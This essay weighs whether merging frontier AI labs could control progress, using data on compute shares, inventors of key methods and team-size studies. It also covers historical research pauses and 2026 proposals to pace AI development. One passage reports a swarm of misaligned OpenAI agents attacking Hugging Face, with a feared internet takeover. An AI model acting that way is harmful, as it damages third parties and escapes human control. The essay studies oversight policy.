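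Frontier training used to be cheap. The 2025 AI Index estimated that the compute for the original transformer cost about $670 in 2017, compared with $79 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Those figures cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which would put its spending on research and training at roughly $8 billion. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

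Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI work.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
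| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The best estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running worldwide, so the five developers used about 38% to 51% of the total. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 28% to 38%. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Merging the three leaders would therefore leave most of the world's AI compute outside the new institution.

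Fewer companies own AI chips than use them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. A government could therefore monitor most large training runs outside China by regulating those five owners, without merging any AI developers.

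The market is also concentrating compute without government help. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another to Anthropic, its competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and would have about 80% within five years if they quadrupled their own each year while the world total tripled. Epoch AI doubts that this growth could continue much longer unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

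### How much of the lead comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they modelled the score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, as the sum of four parts: training compute, the methods available to everyone at the time, the developer's own methods, and an unexplained remainder. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

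Away from the frontier, methods mattered much more. Microsoft, which concentrated on small models, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency could get 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of training data.

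Mertens and colleagues also report that the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, while shared improvements in method contributed only a factor of 7.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute because it starts from Meta's Llama 2, which was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, released four months earlier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at about fivefold for the largest models' training compute and twofold to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency. On those figures, compute and methods have contributed similar amounts.

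Methods can also be important without explaining the differences between developers. If every developer uses the transformer, it explains none of those differences, even though all of them would be far worse without it. The results of Mertens and colleagues show that a small group is unlikely to train the best model, but they provide little evidence about whether it could invent something the best model depends on.

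### Eight methods and their inventors

The table below lists who first published each of eight well-known methods and which organisations showed that it worked in large systems. Choosing famous examples biases the sample, so the proportions are only illustrative.

| Method | Purpose | First published by | Proved at scale by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014) | Lets a model focus on the relevant parts of its input | Three researchers at Jacobs University Bremen and the University of Montreal | Google, in its translation service |
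| Adam (2014) | Adjusts the size of each training step | Two researchers at the universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | Nearly every large developer |
| Transformer (2017) | Builds a whole model around attention | Eight researchers, nearly all at Google | Google and OpenAI |
| Low-rank adaptation (2021) | Adapts a large model cheaply by training a small addition to it | Eight researchers at Microsoft | Microsoft, on GPT-3 |
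| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less use of slow memory | Five researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo | Meta, among others |
| Direct preference optimisation (2023) | Trains a model on people's preferences in one simple step | Six researchers at Stanford | Meta, in Llama 3 |
| Muon (2024) | Replaces Adam for much of a model and trains it faster | Keller Jordan and a few collaborators, in a blog post | Moonshot AI |
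| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | Rewards a model for reaching correct answers | OpenAI, without full details | OpenAI, then DeepSeek |

Small groups outside the big companies published five of the eight. But in every case, a company with far more compute showed what the method could do in a large model. The inventors often moved to such companies. Diederik Kingma, who co-invented Adam, was one of OpenAI's founding researchers, and OpenAI hired Jordan soon after Muon appeared.

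Muon is close to what the LessWrong commenter feared. Jordan developed it while competing to train a model on the scale of GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight chips, and he shared it publicly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, then scaled it up. If the leading American companies had merged, the merged company could have declined to use Muon, but it would have had no control over Moonshot AI. No harm followed, since Muon makes training cheaper but doesn't by itself give a model any dangerous new ability.

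The table probably overstates academics' contribution, because they have to publish to advance their careers, while companies increasingly keep their methods secret. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of 2025's 95 notable models, so some important recent inventions may be missing from any public list. Credit also depends partly on how far back one traces a method. Researchers at Stanford and Google had trained models on the models' own successful reasoning two years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the transformer's inventors built on the attention method developed in Bremen and Montreal.

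### The compute behind a discovery

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures how much hardware inventors needed. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training improvements that Meta or DeepSeek had used in their open models and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A machine with eight H100s running at 40% of its top speed could repeat all their experiments in about three and a half hours. A quarter of the improvements needed hardly any computation because they were faster ways of getting exactly the same result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. Microsoft's ZeRO, for example, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, required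 the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have made under a strict compute limit. About half would still have been possible if a regulator had limited each project to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

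That conclusion may be too strong for the inventions that matter most now. Barnett counted only the experiments researchers published, leaving out failures and much of the later testing on large models. He also left out closed companies' secret methods and everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. On the other hand, researchers facing a limit on compute would have used it more carefully.

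The computation needed to invent new methods has also grown, rising about 2.5-fold each year among improvements that needed a substantial amount. If the trends continue, a typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would exclude most individuals, but it is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so many start-ups and some universities could still afford it.

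Small groups may also find it hard to recognise a major discovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from a new method as the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same performance. Researchers had often treated this gain as fixed for each method. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of several designs and found that it can grow with the amount of compute used. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the older LSTM design at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They estimate a factor of 77 at the largest scales that developers used in 2017.

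Most of the other methods they tested, including the choice of Adam over an older optimiser, gave modest gains that did not grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency at 2023 levels of compute. Measured in logarithms, so that gains from different methods add up, 88% of it came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and Google DeepMind published the better rule in 2022. On this evidence, large companies produced most of the gain in efficiency, though small groups produced five of the eight methods in the table.

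Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so their larger figures are extrapolations. They also left out improvements in data selection, which they considered too uncertain to measure. But if they are broadly right, a method that greatly improves large models could look like a minor improvement on a small group's machine. The inventor might publish it without realising its importance, which a large company might discover only after testing it. A small group would therefore be less likely to set off a sudden leap by itself, but asking inventors to keep dangerous ideas quiet would not be enough.

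Methods that work best at scale mainly help developers who already have the most compute, and secrecy helps them too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how cheaper systems catch up with the frontier. It assumes that everyone benefits from better methods, but acknowledges that smaller developers could progress much more slowly if the leaders kept their improvements secret.

### Whether small teams are more inventive

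Research on science as a whole once seemed to show that small teams have a special talent for new ideas. In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one on a disruption index:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

For a scientific paper, N_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of the work it cited, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only the older work. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the older work, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A value of D near 1 means the paper displaced its predecessors, and a value near −1 means it developed their ideas.

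An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that as teams grew from one member to 50, their average disruption ranking fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, so individual preferences for team size don't fully explain it.

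Other researchers have disputed the measure ever since. Petersen and colleagues (2024) argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index is distorted because papers now cite more references. After adjusting for this and other changes over time, they found that disruption rose slightly with team size, but they considered the increase no greater than noise. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the critics had counted only five years of citations, while small teams' most original work can take a decade or more to be recognized.

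Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested the link between team size and disruptiveness in 320 defensible ways on one set of 108,322 papers, about four-fifths of them in biology and medicine. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of the analyses and significantly more disruptive in 38. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that the original finding was probably real but that the effect was so small it might not matter in practice.

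The dispute sharpened in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). Huang and Xie pointed out that larger teams cite more references, and that a long reference list lowers the index almost automatically because later papers are more likely to cite something on it. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the original pattern reversed. They then proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

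Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month to defend the original index. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, they argue that averaging across references gives obscure ones too much weight. For example, a paper might have 1,000 citations, 900 of them from papers that also cite a famous predecessor with 2,000 citations. The paper scores (100 − 900)/2,100, or −0.38, against that predecessor, but it cannot score below 0.8 against an obscure reference with 100 citations. If it cites nine such references as well, its average is at least 0.68, so a paper that mostly extended one famous result looks highly disruptive. They found that 106 of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the old index had positive scores on the new one.

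Huang and Xie have a good reply on one point, since their new index ranks recognised breakthroughs above ordinary papers much more reliably. But a breakthrough can develop an existing idea, so this test measures how well an index detects importance as well as disruption. The direction of the effect remains unsettled, and Wu and colleagues' original evidence is especially weak for AI. They found consistent exceptions in computer science and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and their data on scientific papers left out conference papers.

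Even a large and reliable effect would not count strongly against consolidation, because a small team can work inside a large institution. Nearly all of the eight people who invented the transformer worked at one of the world's largest companies. A single AI project could likewise divide its researchers into small groups and let them choose their own problems. But small teams may lose their advantage in such a project. Wu and colleagues found that, among papers supported by major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. They suggest that reviewers may favour conservative proposals, or that teams may stick too closely to the plans they promised to follow.

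### AI agents as researchers

AI agents can now write code and run experiments, which could help small groups because they are short of staff. A group of five could rent hundreds of agents for less than the cost of hiring a few engineers. But agents also run on chips, and somebody still has to pay for the experiments they design.

Suppose a small group has five researchers and eight chips, a company has 500 researchers and 100,000 chips, and each one's research output is proportional to the square root of the product of its labour and its chips. The company then produces about 1,100 times as much. If agents take over all the labour and each side runs them in proportion to its chips, the gap grows to 12,500 times. If agents become so cheap that both sides have as much labour as they can use, the gap shrinks to about 110 times. The numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the gap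 depends on what limits research once agents are plentiful.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data from four AI developers. In one version of their model, it could do so easily. In another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, it hardly could. Gundlach and colleagues' results support the second version for methods like the transformer, whose advantage appears mainly at scale, while Barnett's support the first for the many improvements that researchers could test on eight chips.

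Large companies also gain more from the same discovery. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. For a company that spends billions of dollars on compute, a 1% saving would pay for many researchers, while a group with eight chips would save very little.

Access may matter as much as cost. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models for internal use, everyone else will have weaker research agents. Chips have also become more expensive to rent, with prices up about 30% in 2026 as of May, according to Epoch AI. Most likely, each small group will fall further behind the leading companies, while many more small groups become able to do serious research. Their combined chance of inventing something important could therefore rise even as the chance that any of them trains a frontier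 model falls.

### Reconsidering the odds of four or five to one

If the commenter meant training the first AGI, odds of four or five to one now seem to overstate small groups' chances. The counts of notable models are weak evidence because of how Epoch AI selects them, but the compute figures are stronger. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than 200,000 times as much compute as a group with eight H100s, and compute explains most of the performance of frontier models. A small group would probably need a method so efficient that this advantage hardly mattered, and it would have to build the system before a large company adopted the method. Odds of fifty to one seem easier to defend than five to one, though no data can determine the exact odds.

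This changes the earlier calculation about slowing down. At fifty to one, halving the big laboratories' pace raises the chance that outsiders come first from 2% to only about 4%. Small groups would therefore be much less likely to beat a slower institution than they would at five to one.

If the commenter meant inventing the decisive method, the odds are closer to even. Small groups produced five of the eight methods in the table and could have afforded about half of the 36 on Barnett's list. Large companies probably have the advantage in methods that only work at scale, and they may have made important discoveries in secret. Odds of two to one in their favour might be a reasonable guess. Halving the large companies' pace would then make the two groups equally likely to invent the method first, although somebody with a lot of compute would usually still have to build the system.

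The choice between a big laboratory and a small group also leaves out the most capable outsiders, which are other large companies. A merger of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which together produced 38 of 2025's 95 notable models, would leave out Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even a merger of every American developer would leave out the 30 models that China produced. A consolidated American institution's odds of staying ahead of outsiders depend much more on large competitors, especially foreign ones, than on lone inventors.

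Public forecasts are more often about when AGI will arrive than who will build it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds it first, with a Chinese national project a few months behind. The scenario is a detailed story and is not meant to estimate each developer's odds. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's compute, which would make them more likely to train the first AGI if larger models remain the way to build it. But it expects the leaders' compute to grow more slowly once they are using most of what exists. Better methods would then account for more of the progress, and the people who invent them are much harder to bring into one institution than the companies that own data centres.

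## Whether researchers have held back voluntarily

No institution could employ everyone who might invent a dangerous method, so its success would depend partly on whether people outside it held back voluntarily. The LessWrong commenter expected that some independent researchers and small groups would not. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is more hopeful and thinks people who worry about AI have dismissed slowing it down far too quickly, often because they assume that restraining a valuable technology would be unprecedented.

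Grace lists technologies, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning, that probably have great economic value but that people have pursued much more slowly than they could because of safety or ethical concerns. Countries have barely tried to modify people genetically, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement not to. Grace also argues that coordination doesn't require a world government. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because hardly anyone would gain by it. If AI developers came to see unsafe superintelligence the same way, nobody would need to police them.

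Grace offers the list as a set of guesses, and it mixes voluntary restraint with obedience. For example, researchers stopped testing strep A vaccines on people from the 1970s to the 2000s because the US Food and Drug Administration banned the trials. Grace also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928 but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, so economic forces can be weaker than people assume. That is harder to believe of AI, now that companies spend close to $1 trillion a year on its chips and data centres. The examples make a slowdown seem less far-fetched, but cases where somebody asked researchers to stop and had little power to make them are a better test of voluntary restraint.

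### Nuclear physicists, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. Only a few teams could check this, chiefly Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie, suggesting that they might need to keep such results out of the journals.

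Joliot-Curie did not reply. His team found the neutrons, and his colleague Lew Kowarski took the paper to the airport so it would reach *Nature* sooner. The journal printed it on 18 March. The Columbia teams had just sent similar papers to an American journal and asked it to hold them back. Fermi disliked the delay but accepted it. At the end of March one of Szilard's allies cabled Paris, and British physicists said they would cooperate. Joliot-Curie's team answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because news of related American work had already reached the press. The Columbia papers came out in April, so the restraint lasted about a month. On 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released, and within days scientists in two German cities had alerted officials to uranium's potential.

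A second attempt worked better. In 1940, with Europe at war, Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. The same year Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. Papers kept their original submission dates, so authors did not lose credit for their discoveries. The arrangement lasted until the government took over both the research and its secrecy. German physicists relied on a mistaken measurement of their own and chose heavy water, which was much scarcer than graphite, though historians disagree about how much difference Fermi's figure would have made. In 1942, however, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed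 the reason and wrote to Stalin.

Secrecy about fission research failed when it needed every author's consent but lasted once a few editors managed it. Breit's committee also had an easier job because Germany had occupied Paris in June 1940, so Breit never had to persuade Joliot-Curie. Grace suggests a similar scheme for AI, in which a journal would verify a result and record who found it first without releasing the details. Researchers could still post their methods online themselves.

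### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting genes from animal viruses into them. Few laboratories had mastered the technique by then. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, supplied the most useful plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries new genes into a bacterium, and asked recipients to promise in writing not to use it for the riskiest work.

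Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. James Watson had signed the letter but now argued for simply ending the pause.

Restraint became harder once a valuable product was in sight. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. The next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified and had to destroy the results. Genentech, then a tiny company, was the first to produce human insulin, in 1978. It used a gene its collaborators had synthesized, and the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA.

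### Transmissible bird flu, 2012–13

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that the work could cause an accident or show terrorists how to make the virus. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on work that might make the virus spread more easily between mammals. They later extended the pause to a year, although scientists with American funding had to wait for new government rules before resuming.

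No breach of this pause is known either, but it required little of the participants. The signatories made up much of a small field, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the experiments that caused the alarm. Both published their results in full during the pause. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding similar work on flu and two other viruses. This compulsory halt lasted more than three years, three times as long as the voluntary pause.

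### Gene-edited babies, 2018

Editing human embryos was a harder case, because CRISPR gene editing is cheap and hundreds of laboratories and fertility clinics could have tried it. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed, but nobody signed a pledge. In 2017 the US National Academies reported that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, and some scientists read this as loosening the earlier statement.

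He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Researchers had held back for just under three years. Chinese investigators found that he had forged his ethical approval, and at the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had told him they disapproved, but none made the plans public.

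Grace cites the prison sentence as a sign that the norm survived. The punishment probably deterred others, since no rush of imitators followed. But punishment after the fact would help much less with an AI that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone ran it.

### The 2023 letter and the early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Perhaps half a dozen companies could have trained such a system, and none agreed to stop. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, that month. In May Google said it was already training Gemini.

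OpenAI came closest to complying with the letter's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he criticised the letter. No rival released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within the six months, but OpenAI's rivals were still catching up, so this is weak evidence that they held back.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause would have made little sense then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for laboratory research. It is a weaker objection to pausing so that governments could prepare, because in 2026 the companies' own employees complained that the world still had no tools for controlling the pace of development.

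From July 2023, 16 of the companies also signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the signatories' public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored badly.

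None of these commitments required anyone to slow down. OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. In 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, unnamed sources told Fortune that the team had never received close to that much.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for the means to slow development later, but did not promise to hold back themselves. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing tools for slowing development without waiting for the government.

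The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer. They have a great deal of influence over how fast their own companies move. If they felt unable to slow down alone, the main obstacle was probably not a lack of authority within their companies.

On 12 September Amodei called for an actual slowdown because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain that time without halting training.

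Amodei's plan had three parts, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which was to let embedded evaluators into the company immediately. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

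Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives three levels:

- Banned uses: governments forbid narrow and obviously dangerous applications, such as making biological weapons. Amodei considered this the most feasible.
- Testing: countries check models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
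- A speed limit: countries restrict how fast AI systems may develop improved versions of themselves. This would be harder still.

Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and compared such a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. But Rendall and colleagues observed that AI is much harder to count than missiles.

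Other leaders responded warmly. ABC News reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and thought it could work on safety without waiting for legislation. Musk agreed that development should slow down. OpenAI delayed selling shares to the public while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic, which had made the first call, went ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

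### Embedded evaluators in practice

Under Amodei's proposal, a team from an organisation such as METR would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors can influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties.

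A METR review that began in August, before the pledge, gives some idea of what evaluators can find. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed its staff and published the results on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

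The finding does not prove that Anthropic ignored its chief executive, because much of the period came before the September essay and a large research programme takes time to change course. But it shows why slowing down is harder than it sounds. If AI tools double what each researcher achieves, a company would have to halve its effort just to keep its old pace. To METR's credit, the review also shows that invited evaluators can embarrass their host, although METR could only publish the speed of the research and had no power to reduce it.

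Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. The "morally binding" accord left audits to the companies' own boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought the terms amounted to pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves. They differed considerably from what Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier.

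### A wait of 14 days

On 30 November Anthropic accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes principles for a law that would include a limit on how fast AI improves itself. As a small first version of that limit, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the company is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

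Suppose that, without a wait, each model would help build the next in 90 days. If all research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would make each cycle 16% longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 67% to 100% longer. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. An earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues for US companies suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14 days.

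The pledge disappointed people who wanted a real slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, but now thought 85 was more accurate than 50. If runaway improvement took six more generations of Claude, as Häggström optimistically supposes, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

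In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. In Lifland's view, a pause would show China that the United States was serious, and if negotiations failed, American companies could resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two disagree largely about how long alignment will take. If it needs only another year or two, American companies might be able to slow down enough without an international deal.

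Amodei expects good practices to spread by example, which he calls a "race to the top". New recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Mowshowitz also objects that by staying in the lead so that rivals will copy its safety practices, Anthropic gives them a reason to go faster. So far rivals have copied the measures that slow them down the least.

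### How to measure the pace

AI companies cannot keep to a limit on the pace of development until they agree on how to measure that pace. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean or how to enforce it, and warned that policymakers would eventually turn to a flawed version if nobody developed a better one. In December, Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure the rate of improvement and when to slow down.

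The answer can depend heavily on the measure used. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. For roughly the same company and year, METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed. The baselines differ, and code is an input to research rather than a result, but a rule that took effect when development became five times as fast would apply under the first measure and not the second. Each company also has a reason to prefer measures that make it look slow.

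In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats tracking risk and restraining development as separate abilities that are both necessary for safety. The data-sharing is progress in tracking risk, since no rivals shared such data in 2023. It would lead to restraint only if the companies also agreed on which results should make them stop.

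### Antitrust law and rivals

Antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to hold back a product, even if they were willing. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement of this kind could easily count as one. Intending to protect the public may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. In 1969 the big American car makers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment.

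The law allows each company to slow down alone, watch what the others do, and join them in lobbying for a law that binds everyone. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. The legal risk comes from promising one another to delay a model or limit research, and the consumers who sued four AI developers in September alleged such an agreement. This helps reconcile Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption with Amodei's that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. A company needs no exemption to let in evaluators, but might need one to agree with other companies on a limit to the pace of development. Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an exemption a ruse, are right at least that the law doesn't explain why each company has done so little by itself.

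Competition for customers, staff and investors is a bigger reason for the lack of voluntary restraint. ABC News also lists pushback from President Trump and fear of losing to China as obstacles.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the fear of China is exaggerated because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies shared nine units of compute equally, each would have 1.8, against one unit for a Chinese project that had pooled everything. A company with a smaller share might already be behind. People who favour consolidation could use this to argue for an American merger.

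### Whether refusal is peculiar to small groups

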